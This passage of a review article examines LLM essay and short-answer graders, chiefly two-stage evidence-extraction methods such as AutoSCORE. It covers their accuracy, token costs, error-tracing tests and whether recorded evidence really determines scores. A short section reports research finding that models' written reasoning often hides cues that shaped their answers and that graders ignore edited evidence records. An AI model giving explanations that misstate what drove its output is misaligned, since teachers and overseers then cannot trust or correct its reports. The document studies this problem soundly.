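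Safilian and colleagues refined RATAS's prompts with human feedback but describe no similar effort for the direct prompt. They also don't explain how they selected the 417 answers from about 1,500. RATAS adds up yes/no decisions, so even a fair version of this test would measure the effect of decomposition and fixed rules, not whether a model scores better after reading an evidence record.

Whether a finer structure helps may depend on the rubric. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compares holistic and analytic rubrics using GPT-4o and a Llama model. For one essay question with a complicated holistic rubric, four of the five analytic versions gave rankings slightly closer to the human ones (Kendall's tau of 0.439 to 0.464, compared with 0.437 for the holistic rubric). In an instruction-following task, however, the analytic version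 lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.536 to 0.167. These results fit Wang and colleagues' suggestion that extra structure helps most with complex rubrics, but the gains on the complex rubric were tiny compared with the loss on the other task.

### Reasoning models and models from 2026

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues compared AutoSCORE with a single call on a reasoning model or on any model released in 2026, so their results may not apply to the models that schools would use now.

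Xiong and colleagues provide indirect evidence from GPT-OSS-120B, a 2025 reasoning model. The evidence-centered prompts improved its scores even though it could already reason before replying. So a model's own reasoning doesn't necessarily make a request for evidence redundant, at least when the request comes with a fuller description of the task.

More reasoning seems to add little when the model already has a rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch ran the three 2026 models in their study, Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek, at the default setting and again at high effort, which makes a model reason for longer. At high effort, Luna wrote 1.45 times as many tokens and Gemini 2.8 times as many, but no model's overall accuracy on the nine datasets changed by more than 0.5 percentage points. Of the 27 changes, one for each model on each dataset, only Gemini's gain of 2.5 points on the ELLIPSE essays remained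 significant after correction for the number of tests.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about exams. A frontier model writes the rubric once for each exam, and other models then grade with it. Small models at low effort gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of grader accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, the graders became more lenient and disagreed more, and reasoning effort began to affect the scores. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer it contained. An essay question has no official answer, so this may not apply to essays.

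If more computing barely changes the scores, a second call would have to help in another way, such as by directing the model to parts of the answer it would have missed. Results from listing claims suggest that whether this helps depends on the material. Zhang tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 from 2026. On QAMPARI, whose questions have long lists of answers, the holistic rubric was 1.75 to 7 points more accurate than listing the claims in an answer and checking each one, and it used 176 to 293 fewer tokens per call. On another dataset, listing the claims was at least as accurate as the holistic rubric with every model.

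### Tokens and money

Hong and colleagues counted the tokens that each method used per text with GPT-4o-mini, including both what the model read and what it wrote.

| Dataset | Direct | AutoSCORE | RULERS | MTS | AutoSCORE ÷ direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 1,421 | 3,720 | 4,812 | 5,774 | 2.6 |
| DREsS | 1,048 | 2,218 | 3,592 | 3,936 | 2.1 |
| SummHF | 1,533 | 2,155 | 3,440 | 3,843 | 1.4 |
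| WebNLG | 486 | 1,348 | 1,869 | 2,104 | 2.8 |

RULERS used more tokens than AutoSCORE on every dataset, even though it grades a text in one call, because the model has to read a long checklist and write 20 decisions with supporting quotes. But a structured method can use fewer tokens than direct scoring, as CheckEval did on ASAP 2.0, with 1,255 per essay.

These ratios don't translate directly into price, because providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for the ones it reads. Going by the costs that Rao and Callison-Burch report, Luna costs $0.20 per million tokens read and about $1.20 per million written. AutoSCORE used about 2,300 more tokens per ASAP 2.0 essay than direct scoring, or 17 million more for all 7,421 essays. At Luna's prices, that would cost between $3 and $20, depending on how many of the tokens the model wrote. That is a small expense for a school, but it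 adds up for a company that grades millions of chatbot replies.

Judging each criterion in a separate call also raises the cost, because it takes more requests. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 5,003 requests to judge every criterion separately and 1,021 to judge each rubric as a whole, though the cost rose much less than the number of requests.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
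|---|---|---|---|
| One call per criterion | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
| One call per rubric | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |
| Ratio | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.23 (1.56 at list prices) |
| Ratio without prompt caching | 2.36 | 1.79 | 1.83 at list prices |

DeepSeek has two ratios because Rao and Callison-Burch accessed it through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various providers. OpenRouter used a different mix of providers for each of the two sets of calls, so the bills aren't directly comparable.

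Much of the cost is the same whether the model judges criteria separately or together, because it has to write a verdict and an explanation for each one. The text the models wrote accounted for 56% to 79% of the cost of judging criteria separately. The difference in cost was larger for longer rubrics. Judging criteria separately with Luna cost 1.35 times as much as judging them together on HealthBench, which averaged 2 criteria per reply, and 2.33 times as much on RiceChem, a set of chemistry answers that averaged 6.8.

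Prompt caching further reduced the cost for Luna and DeepSeek. A provider can store its processing of the start of a prompt and charge less when a later prompt starts with exactly the same text. Each separate call began with the same instructions of about 1,600 tokens, and Luna's provider charged the lower price for 80% of prompt tokens. Gemini's provider reported no cached tokens.

The discount covered little more than those instructions. The prompts gave the criterion before the student's answer, so two calls about the same answer matched only up to the criterion. The answer therefore cost full price in almost every call to Luna. If the answer had come before the criterion, later calls could have reused it.

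A two-stage grader could also reuse cached text. Its prompts could begin with the question and rubric, which are the same for the whole class, then give the student's answer and end with the instructions for the stage. The scorer's call could then reuse everything before the instructions. If each prompt begins with its own instructions, the rubric and the answer are charged at full price twice. The evidence-centered prompts of Xiong and colleagues already put the student's story last, so the long explanation before it could be cached for a whole class.

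Some graders now cost far less because they generate no text. Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, returns only a probability for each permitted verdict. It judged all nine datasets for $0.063, about one twenty-ninth of the cost of Luna's separate calls. Rao and Callison-Burch compared its accuracy with that of the three language models in 27 cases. Jev was significantly better in 4 and significantly worse in 4, and the other 19 showed no significant difference. Someone who only wants verdicts may therefore not need to pay for even a single call to a language model, but a model like Jev can't quote the sentence that earned a mark.

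### Time, templates and marked examples

A two-stage grader is also slower, because the scorer can't start until the extractor has finished, whereas calls that judge separate criteria can run at the same time. Wang and colleagues found that all three models took longer per answer with AutoSCORE on the English question. In tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, Luna typically took 4 to 6.6 seconds to judge a whole rubric, and a second call of the same length would double that. The delay hardly matters for exams that a program marks overnight, but a student waiting for feedback on a draft might notice it.

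Preparing for two-stage grading can cost more than the model calls. AutoSCORE needs a new template for every rubric, so the ten short-answer questions in ASAP would need ten. Someone also has to check that the extractor fills in the templates correctly. Wang and colleagues did this for two questions by having two trained annotators independently identify the components in 628 answers, then settling their disagreements. Direct scoring needs none of this because the teacher's rubric goes straight into the prompt.

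A model can do some of the preparation, as it does for RULERS' checklist. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* recommends paying for a strong model at this stage and using cheap ones to grade. A person would still have to review the result.

Calibration requires answers that people have already marked. If an essay takes five minutes to mark, marking the 200 examples for RULERS takes almost 17 hours, or twice that with two raters. A teacher with a class of 30 would have to mark far more essays than the program would then mark for them. A state exam with thousands of essays could easily spare the time, and its organizers probably have marked examples already.

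Fewer examples are sometimes enough. On ASAP 2.0, RULERS reached a QWK of 0.693 with 50 examples and 0.708 with 200. The difference was larger on DREsS, where it reached 0.462 with 50 and 0.529 with 200. Calibrated direct scoring reached 0.541 on ASAP 2.0 with either number. AutoSCORE and uncalibrated direct scoring can run without any marked answers, but a school would still need some to check how accurate the scores are.

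### An experiment that would settle the accuracy question

Each existing comparison changes several things at once. An experiment with five graders could separate the effects of these changes if all five used the same model, rubrics and answers.

| Grader | Calls | What the model writes before the score | Does the scorer see the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 1 | Nothing | Yes |
| Free reasoning | 1 | Reasoning about as long as an evidence record | Yes |
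| Evidence first | 1 | The evidence record | Yes |
| Record-plus-answer | 2 | The evidence record | Yes |
| Record-only | 2 | The evidence record | No |

If free reasoning beat the score-only grader, that would mean writing of any kind helps. Any further gain from extracting evidence first would be due to the evidence. The record-plus-answer grader would use the same template as the evidence-first grader, so a difference between them would show what the second call adds. The record-only grader would show how much accuracy depends on the scorer rereading the answer. A second call costs money, so the researchers should also run the evidence-first grader twice and average its scores, to see whether that is a better use of a similar budget.

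People with no stake in any of the methods should write the templates and finalize them before anyone sees a score. The experiment would need many rubrics, from lists of facts to holistic descriptions of essays, because four are too few to show which kinds benefit from extraction. It should include current reasoning models at low and high effort. The researchers should report QWK before and after calibrating every grader with the same information, including answer length.

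The comparison would also need several thousand answers. In Hong and colleagues' results, the standard error of QWK was about 0.008 with 7,421 essays and over 0.02 with 611 texts, so a difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance in a set of a few hundred. Each grader should also run more than once, because 7% to 14% of the verdicts changed when Rao and Callison-Burch repeated identical requests.

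Running five graders once on 5,000 answers, at 4,000 tokens per answer for each grader, would use 100 million tokens and cost at most $120 at Luna's prices. Most of the money would go to writing the templates and finding answers with reliable human scores. If the evidence-first grader were as accurate as the record-plus-answer grader, a school would need a reason other than accuracy to pay for the second call.

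## Whether a wrong score can be traced to one stage

Apart from accuracy, one reason to use a second call is error isolation, which means being able to tell which stage of a grader caused a wrong score. If a two-stage grader marks a class too harshly because the extractor overlooks evidence, the developer should rewrite the extractor's instructions. A better extractor won't help if the records are fine but the scorer applies the rubric too strictly. Wang and colleagues write that AutoSCORE's design, unlike single-pass scoring, makes error isolation possible. For this claim they cite a paper about a system that automates machine learning, but they report no experiment of their own.

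A saved record of the extracted evidence makes mistakes easier to spot, because a teacher can compare it with the student's answer. But a mistake in the record didn't necessarily cause a wrong score. The scorer may not have used the faulty entry, or it might have given the same score from a correct record. To find the cause, someone has to correct the record and see whether the score changes.

### Replacing the record with a correct one

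Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, did this with a program that captions photographs. A visual detector listed words for what was in the photo, a language model turned the words into candidate captions, and a reranker chose the best one. People hired online corrected one component's output, and the researchers ran the rest of the program on the corrected version.

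A captioning program produced satisfactory captions for 57.8% of 1,000 photos. From that baseline, correcting the detector's word lists raised the share to 68.0%, removing bad candidate captions raised it to 59.3%, and correcting the reranker's choice raised it to 73.6%. The program's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

The same test would work for a two-stage grader:

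1. People read each answer and write a correct record, Z*. They don't see the human score or the extractor's record, Z.
2. The scorer grades the answer once from Z and once from Z*, with the same instructions.
3. The researchers compare both scores with the human score.

| Score from Z | Score from Z* | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No error in the score |
| Wrong | Right | The extractor |
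| Wrong | Wrong | The scorer or the rubric |
| Right | Wrong | Two errors that cancel out |

When both scores are wrong, a person can narrow down the cause by applying the rubric to Z*. If that gives the human score, the scorer misapplied the rubric. If it doesn't, the template may lack something the rubric requires, the rubric may be ambiguous, or the human score may be wrong. Both stages can also contribute to the error. If the human score is 3, and the scorer gives a 1 from Z and a 2 from Z*, each stage accounts for one of the missing points.

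Errors that cancel out are easy to miss because the final score is right. Suppose a pupil's answer about the toy cars has a valid conclusion and one improvement, which makes it worth 2. The extractor wrongly counts a vague remark as another improvement, and the scorer is too strict by one point. The scorer gives a 2 instead of a 3 from Z, which matches the human score. It gives a 1 from Z*, so fixing only the extractor would make this score worse.

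Nushi and colleagues found such cases in their captions. For a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and generated a caption about a person instead.

The scorer should grade from each record several times, because a model's verdicts can change between identical requests and a single pair of scores could differ by chance.

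### When the scorer can also read the answer

The test gives a clear result for a record-only scorer, because the record is its only information about the answer. AutoSCORE's scorer can also use the answer to correct the record, which may improve the scores but makes their errors harder to trace.

If the extractor misses the toy-car pupil's remark about repeating each run, a scorer that sees only the record gives a 2 from Z and a 3 from Z*, which shows that the extractor is at fault. A scorer that also sees the pupil's answer may give a 3 both times, and the test then finds no error. A developer who counted faults this way would overestimate the extractor's accuracy.

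The scorer can also override a correct record. If it rereads the answer and decides that repeating each run isn't an improvement, it may give a 2 whether it receives Z or Z*. The table correctly attributes this error to the scorer, but doesn't show what kind of error it was. The scorer may have misapplied the rubric to the record, or it may have done its own extraction and got it wrong. In the second case, the remedy could be to stop showing it the answer.

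Researchers can separate these effects by running the scorer on Z and on Z*, each with and without the answer. Comparing the two scores without the answer shows how much harm the extractor's mistakes alone would do. The scores with the answer show how often the scorer makes up for errors in the record and how often it contradicts a correct record.

### Applying the test to the plastics answer

In Wang and colleagues' plastics example, the record lists the student's change about the weight but not the one about the type of plastic. Counting both would raise the score from 2 to 3.

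The test would need a correct record and a human score, but this answer has no human score. Before writing the record, people have to decide whether naming the plastic is an improvement. The table shows the four possible results if the scorer follows the rubric exactly.

| Changes that Z* accepts | Human score | Score from Z | Score from Z* | What the test indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 2 | 3 | The extractor is at fault |
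| Only the weight | 2 | 2 | 2 | No error |
| Only the weight | 3 | 2 | 2 | The scorer or the rubric is at fault |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 3 | Two errors cancel out |

In the last two rows, the people who wrote the record and the person who scored the answer disagree about what counts as an improvement. The scorer made no mistake in either row, so the test shows that the rubric is unclear. Whoever is responsible for the rubric would have to define an improvement before anyone could say that the extractor had failed.

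AutoSCORE's extractor finds passages, but it also decides whether a conclusion is valid and whether a suggestion is good enough to count. Disagreements about the rubric will therefore often look like extraction errors. Adding a template field for rejected suggestions and the reason for each rejection could make these disagreements easier to recognize. If "what kind of plastic" appeared there, a teacher would know that the extractor had found the phrase and rejected it, and could disagree with that decision.

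### How often AutoSCORE's records were correct

Wang and colleagues did measure how often the extractor's records matched those of their annotators.

| Entry in the record | Answers checked | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Science: valid conclusion, true or false | 258 | 89.9% |
| Science: number of design improvements | 258 | 71.7% |
| Science: number of validity improvements | 258 | 89.5% |
| Biology: number of key elements | 370 | 85.9% |

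They conclude that the scorer can trust the records. But they report accuracy separately for each of the three science entries and don't report how often all three were right in the same answer. That share must be between 51.1% and 71.7%. The upper limit is the accuracy of the least accurate entry. The lower limit assumes that no answer had more than one wrong entry, so the error rates add up to 48.9% (10.1 + 28.3 + 10.5). If the errors were independent, the share would be 58%.

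A count can also be correct when the evidence is wrong, because an extractor that misses one improvement and accepts an invalid one still gets the right total. Wang and colleagues do not report checking the text of the records, so the share of fully correct records could be even lower.

However, many wrong entries don't affect the score. Under the rule from the toy-car example, an answer gets one point for a valid conclusion and one for each improvement, up to two. The invented records below show which mistakes change the score.

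| Correct record | Extractor's record | Correct score | Score from the extractor's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid conclusion, 1 design, 1 validity | Valid conclusion, 2 design, 0 validity | 3 | 3 |
| Valid conclusion, 3 design, 0 validity | Valid conclusion, 2 design, 0 validity | 3 | 3 |
| No valid conclusion, 2 design, 0 validity | Valid conclusion, 1 design, 0 validity | 2 | 2 |
| Valid conclusion, 1 design, 0 validity | Valid conclusion, 0 design, 0 validity | 2 | 1 |

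In the first row, the extractor put an improvement under the wrong heading. In the second, it missed an improvement that the student didn't need for full marks. The third has two mistakes that offset each other, and only the fourth changes the score.

But wrong headings can't explain most of the errors in the design count, because an improvement under the wrong heading makes both counts wrong. The design count was wrong in 28.3% of answers and the validity count in only 10.5%. So in at least 17.8% of answers the design count was wrong and the validity count was right, which made the total number of improvements wrong too. Whether the score changed depends on how many improvements the student had made.

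The biology figures suggest that extraction isn't the only source of error. GPT-4o with AutoSCORE gave exactly the human score to 80.6% of biology answers, while 85.9% of the records in the sample had the right count. Wang and colleagues don't say which model wrote those records. If it was GPT-4o, at least about 5% of answers had a correct count but a wrong score, so correcting the count wouldn't help with them.

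The annotators have already produced most of what is needed for the substitution test. Wang and colleagues could give the scorer the annotators' records for these 628 answers and compare the resulting scores with those it gave from the extractor's records. This comparison would also show whether extraction errors caused the larger Llama model's fall in accuracy on biology.

### How extraction errors reach the score

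An invented example shows how errors from the two stages combine. Suppose an extractor writes a correct record for 800 of 1,000 answers, and the scorer gives the right score to 90% of those. Another 60 answers get the right score despite a wrong record. Let a be the share of correct records, s the scorer's accuracy on correct records, and h the share of wrong records that still lead to the right score. The grader's accuracy is

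a × s + (1 − a) × h = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

Of the 220 wrong scores, 140 follow a wrong record. But not all 140 errors come from the extractor, because the scorer would get some of these answers wrong even from a correct record. If the scorer fails on 10% of those answers too, the substitution test sorts the 1,000 answers as follows.

| Result of the test | Record was correct | Record was wrong | Total |
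|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores right | 720 | 54 | 774 |
| Extractor at fault | 0 | 126 | 126 |
| Scorer or rubric at fault | 80 | 14 | 94 |
| Two errors cancel out | 0 | 6 | 6 |

If every record were correct, 126 wrong scores would become right and 6 right scores would become wrong, bringing accuracy to 90%. A developer can also use the formula to compare smaller improvements. Halving the number of wrong records would raise accuracy from 78% to 84%, while halving the scorer's error rate on correct records would raise it to 82%.

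Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this. Another grader might write correct records for 95% of answers but give the right score to only 80% of those. If 30% of its wrong records still led to the right score, its accuracy would be 77.5%, almost the same as before. Halving its wrong records would add only 1.25 percentage points, while halving the scorer's errors on correct records would add 9.5.

### A substitution test on handwritten homework

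The closest test of this kind on a real grader comes from *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used 513 handwritten solutions by 11 students in a university electrical circuits course. One model transcribed the handwriting and described any diagrams, and then GPT-5.1 graded the transcript. The first stage copied everything the student wrote instead of selecting evidence for the rubric. But GPT-5.1 didn't see the handwriting, so it couldn't correct transcription errors by checking the original.

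GPT-5.1 also graded a set of transcripts that experts had corrected by hand. The table compares its grades with an expert's. The last column is the strictest measure, which requires the same types of error and the same deduction for each.

| Source of the transcript | Transcripts with an error | Agreement on whether the student made a mistake | Agreement on the exact deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
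| Expert-corrected | none assumed | 89.5% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 37.6% | 87.9% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 85.6% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.4% | 75.1% | 56.9% |

The weaker stage depends on which model does the transcribing. Correcting Qwen's transcripts raised agreement on the exact deductions by 17.5 percentage points. Correcting Gemini 3's raised it by 0.2 points, or one solution out of 513. Even with corrected transcripts, GPT-5.1 disagreed with the expert about the deductions for a quarter of the solutions. A graduate teaching assistant who graded the handwriting disagreed with the expert on 18.7%, so some of GPT-5.1's disagreement probably reflects judgements on which people also differ.

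Depending on the model, only 7.6% to 19.6% of transcription errors led to a grading error, because many were in parts of the solution that the rubric didn't cover. Misread symbols and numbers affected grades more often than misread diagrams did.

Sun and colleagues report overall agreement for each set of transcripts, but not how many solutions fell into each of the four outcomes. Better and worse grades can cancel out in those totals. They count about 24 transcription errors by Gemini 3 that led to a grading error, yet correcting all its transcripts brought only one more solution into agreement on the strictest measure. Some solutions may have contained several of those errors, and others may have received a worse grade after the correction. GPT-5.1 graded each transcript only once, with a setting that allows its output to vary, so chance could account for a difference of a few solutions.

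Knowing which transcription errors to expect let Sun and colleagues improve the grades with little human grading. On 821 other solutions, they had GPT-5.1 look for likely transcription errors wherever a student had lost points, then regrade those solutions. A teaching assistant graded the uncertain cases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's transcripts, agreement on the exact deductions rose from 69.9% to 74.4%, and the assistant graded only 3.3% of the solutions. Part of that gain may come from the assistant's grades and from giving the model a second attempt.

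*REC-CBM* (2026) reports a substitution test that is closer to evidence extraction. Its grader first predicts a value for each concept in the rubric, then computes the grade from those values. When the researchers replaced predictions with correct values, accuracy rose, and most of the gain came from correcting the first few concepts. If other graders behave the same way, a developer could concentrate on a few fields of the template. *EssayCBM* (Chaudhary, 2025) describes an essay grader that lets an instructor change a concept's score and see the new grade. This allows the same test on a single essay, but Chaudhary leaves measuring how often instructors agree with the grader's concept scores to future work.

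### Sorting errors by reading them

Other researchers have looked for causes by reading the answers that a model graded wrongly, which can work when the grader saves the output of its first stage. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026) compared students' work with the transcripts and the model's reasons for its grades. Many errors occurred because the model mistranscribed blurry or rotated photos. For some complex rubrics, however, the model accepted solutions that lacked required parts even though the transcript was accurate.

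The cause of a wrong score is harder to find when one call does all the grading. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu et al., 2026) tested models on 224 real answers from high-school mathematics exams. The models analysed each answer against the rubric and then scored it in the same reply. Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points on 64 answers. A language model sorted these 64 cases into categories, and experts corrected its choices.

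- In 26 cases, Gemini misjudged how serious an error was, often by giving partial credit after a calculation error.
- In 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic.
- In 18, unusual formatting or skipped steps confused it.

These categories describe the disagreement between Gemini and the human graders, but they don't identify which part of the grading went wrong. Mao and colleagues write that Gemini often gave partial credit for logic that wasn't in the student's answer. Gemini may have misread the answer as containing that logic, which would be an extraction error, or it may have correctly identified the logic as missing and given credit anyway, which would be a scoring error. A separate record of the extracted evidence that a person could correct would help to distinguish the two.

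### Pointing to the right place

A teacher can trace an error through a record only if the record points to the right part of the answer. A model can judge a criterion correctly and still cite the wrong passage.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured both abilities in GPT-OSS-20B. The model read mathematics solutions written by another model in numbered steps. For each rubric item, it decided whether the solution met the item and named the step the item was about. Two of the researchers annotated the same 664 items from 100 solutions.

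The model's verdict matched the human one on 89.3% of the items. When the model and the human annotation both cited a specific step, it was the same step only 80.7% of the time, so about one time in five, a person following the model's reference would have ended up at a different step from the annotated one. Some of these disagreements may not be mistakes, because an item can concern more than one step. The two percentages also aren't strictly comparable, because a verdict has only two options and a solution can have many steps.

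Asking the model again would rarely expose the problem. When Xie and colleagues had it judge 10 solutions 10 times each, it named the same step 99.7% of the time. Finding the right passage in a student's essay could be harder, since an essay has no numbered steps.

### Two stages that separate something else

Some graders have two stages but don't separate evidence from scoring. *OASIS* (Shakur, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that has processed more than 7,000 recordings and written documents at UT Southwestern Medical Center, mostly from clinical skills exams. Usually, a model first examines the material and writes a free-form reply with evidence, a rationale and a score for each criterion. A second step converts the reply into labelled fields.

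If the conversion fails, OASIS can repeat it from the saved reply without paying to analyse the video again. Conversion errors are also easy to identify by comparing the reply with the field. If the reply gives a student 2 points for a criterion and the field contains a 1, the conversion caused the error. But if the model overlooked something in the video and gave a 2 to a student who deserved a 3, the conversion will copy the 2. Because the same call produces both the evidence and the score, OASIS's two stages can isolate only parsing failures. They can't show whether the model missed evidence or misapplied the rubric.

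Shakur and colleagues also save the prompts, the model's original replies and the version of the rubric for each run. For audio and video, OASIS can make a transcript before grading. A person could correct that transcript and grade it again, as Sun and colleagues did with handwriting. To distinguish a failure to find evidence from a failure to score it, OASIS would also need a scorer that could work from a corrected list of evidence.

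## Whether the recorded evidence explains the score

A record of evidence can help a developer find faults even if it explains the scores poorly. Wang and colleagues write that AutoSCORE's separate steps make its decisions more transparent, but this is true only if the scores come from the recorded evidence. The scorer might instead base a score on the answer as a whole, without using the record. A teacher couldn't tell the difference, because the same quotes would appear beside the same score.

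### Three questions about a quote

Suppose a grader gives the toy-car answer a 3 and records one design improvement, with the quote "same height every time". A teacher could ask three things about that entry:

- Is the quote in the answer?
- Does the quote support the judgement? Here, would releasing the car from the same height really improve the design?
- Did the judgement determine the score? Would the answer have scored less if the grader hadn't counted this improvement?

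A program can check that the quoted words appear in the answer, as RULERS does. That check would also pass if the grader had quoted "the car went furthest on tile" as a design improvement, so someone who knows the rubric has to judge whether the quote supports the entry. Reading the record can't show whether the entry determined the score, so someone has to change the entry and see whether the score changes.

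Researchers often evaluate explanations without testing whether they account for the score. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) measured how similar the models' written reasons were to the raters'. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) describes an essay scorer that learned to write explanations from a larger system's examples. GPT-4o compared 1,000 of the scorer's explanations with the larger system's and rated about two-thirds at least as accurate. The researchers conclude that the explanations convey the reasoning behind the scores. But GPT-4o judged only whether the explanations were correct and relevant, and a model can write a correct explanation for a score it reached in some other way.

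There is good reason to suspect that this happens. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reviews research on whether models' explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what determined the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models often used hidden cues without mentioning them in their step-by-step reasoning. Later research found that reasoning models also seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced them.

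### What the scorer can see

A scorer given both the record and the answer can ignore the record and score the answer directly. Wang and colleagues intend AutoSCORE's scorer to rely mainly on the record, but nothing ensures that it does.

A record-only scorer can't bypass the record in this way, but it could still use the record in unexpected ways. A language model might give a higher score because a quote is well written, even though the only criterion is whether the improvement is there. A fixed rule that counts improvements isn't affected by how well a quote is written.

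### Deleting, replacing and flipping the record

Three tests can show how much a scorer relies on the record. In these tests, the researcher removes the record or makes it wrong on purpose, whereas in the record-substitution test for tracing errors, the researcher gives the scorer a correct record to find out which stage failed. The table shows the expected results for the toy-car answer, which deserves a 3, when the scorer can also see the answer.

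| Test | Record the scorer receives | Score if it follows the record | Score if it follows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Valid conclusion, 1 design, 1 validity | 3 | 3 |
| Deletion | None | No prediction | 3 |
| Replacement | Another pupil's: no valid conclusion, 1 design, 0 validity | 1 | 3 |
| Flipping one field | No valid conclusion, 1 design, 1 validity | 2 | 3 |

Deleting the record is the hardest test to interpret. If the score stays at 3, the record may not have affected the original score, or the scorer may have used it and then, without it, found the same evidence in the answer. If the score changes, the record probably mattered, but the test doesn't show which part. The change could also come from the shorter prompt, and the researcher can check this by replacing the record with irrelevant text of the same length.

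If an answer deserves a 3 and its record is replaced with another pupil's that supports a 1, a score of 1 means that the scorer followed the record, and a 3 means that it followed the answer. But AutoSCORE's scorer is supposed to correct errors in the record, such as quotes that aren't in the answer, so a 3 could mean that it worked as intended. Because the scorer can overrule the record, its scores aren't guaranteed to come from the record.

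Flipping is more precise because the rubric gives the exact score each change should produce. It can also show that a scorer uses some fields and ignores others. Some changes shouldn't affect the score, such as removing an improvement the pupil didn't need for full marks. If the score changes anyway, the scorer isn't applying the rubric to the record.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran the flipping test on 12 open-weight models grading 1,233 chemistry answers from RiceChem. For each answer, the model marked six to eight weighted rubric entries true or false and then gave a total score. The researchers changed some of the entries and asked for a new score, with the student's answer still in the prompt. The table shows how often the score was the correct total for the entries, for six of the models.

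| Model | Correct for its own entries | Correct for the edited entries | Correct both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 44% | 26% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58% | 36% | 22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 71% | 52% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% | 86% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 77% | 64% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83% | 83% | 70% |

Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between the first and last columns, which averages 18 percentage points over the 12 models. They conclude that such records influence a model's answer without reliably determining it. For the larger graders, though, the gap may come mostly from arithmetic mistakes. If a model got the total right 83% of the time with both its own entries and the edited ones, and its mistakes were independent, it would be right both times in about 69% of cases (0.83 × 0.83). Qwen3 235B was right both times in 70%. The three largest models also followed the edited entries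 at least as often as their own.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Somov and colleagues had the models pass the entries to a program that calculated the total. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the gap on the chemistry answers fell to 0.02 or less. It was still 0.26 for Gemma 2 2B, which seems to have had trouble passing the entries on correctly.

On other tasks, models did ignore the edits. In one, they predicted the output of a short computer program after listing the value of each variable at each step. Qwen3 235B's answer agreed with its own list 74% of the time, but with an edited list only 17% of the time. It could work out the output from the program itself, so it didn't need the list. The chemistry graders had no easy way to grade without the rubric, and averaged only 27% accuracy when they didn't fill it in first. A model can easily form an overall impression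 of an essay, so an essay scorer may be more likely than the chemistry graders to ignore the evidence it recorded.

The models were also less likely to follow an edit that corrected a mistaken entry than one that introduced a mistake. This matters because teachers who edit a record are usually correcting it. Part of the difference may arise because only answers that the model had misjudged needed correcting, and those may be harder to score.

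Clearer instructions didn't reliably help. Somov and colleagues told the models that someone might have edited the record and that the edited version took priority. With the strongest wording, the share of chemistry answers that Qwen3 8B got right both times rose from 52% to 63%, but Llama 3.1 8B's share fell from 27% to 17%. Training the models to follow edited records raised Qwen's share to 73%, but Llama's only to 29%. They turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode and tested no proprietary models, so a current reasoning model might follow edits more closely.

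In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) ran a deletion test on the text being scored instead of on a record. Nine language models read transcripts of mathematics lessons and rated the teachers' feedback on a scale from 1 to 7. In a separate prompt, each model named the ten sentences that mattered most. The researchers then removed those sentences one at a time and had the model score the transcript again.

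Removing all ten sentences lowered the average score by 0.39 points for Qwen3 235B, 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.03 for Mistral Small. Removing random sentences of similar length changed these models' scores by less than 0.1, so the sentences that Qwen named had some influence. The effects on individual scores may be larger than these averages suggest, because removing an example of poor feedback should raise the score, and increases offset decreases in the average.

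Bueno and colleagues also trained smaller models on human scores and explained their predictions with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributes to a prediction. They conclude that SHAP's explanations are substantially more faithful than the sentences language models name. But when each model was tested on its own explanations, deleting a sentence changed the score by almost the same amount on average, 0.018 points with SHAP and 0.017 with the language models' choices. The difference was clearer when the sentences chosen for one model were removed and another model rescored the transcript. None of the scorers was clearly better than giving every transcript the same score, so it is uncertain whether the findings apply to accurate graders.

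### Evidence chosen to fit a verdict

A scorer that sees only the record has to base its score on it, but the extractor has read the whole answer and the rubric. The extractor might choose a 3 first and then count a vague remark as a second improvement. The record would lead to a 3, and every test that changes the record would show that the score depends on it, but the teacher wouldn't know that the extractor had chosen the score before recording the evidence.

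Researchers encountered this problem in earlier models that select a passage and make a prediction from it alone. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes one called FRESH. To classify a film review as positive or negative, one model reads the whole review and rates the importance of each word. An extractor keeps the highest-rated 30% or so, and a separate classifier, trained only on such extracts, makes the prediction. Jain and colleagues call the extract a faithful explanation because the classifier receives no other text.

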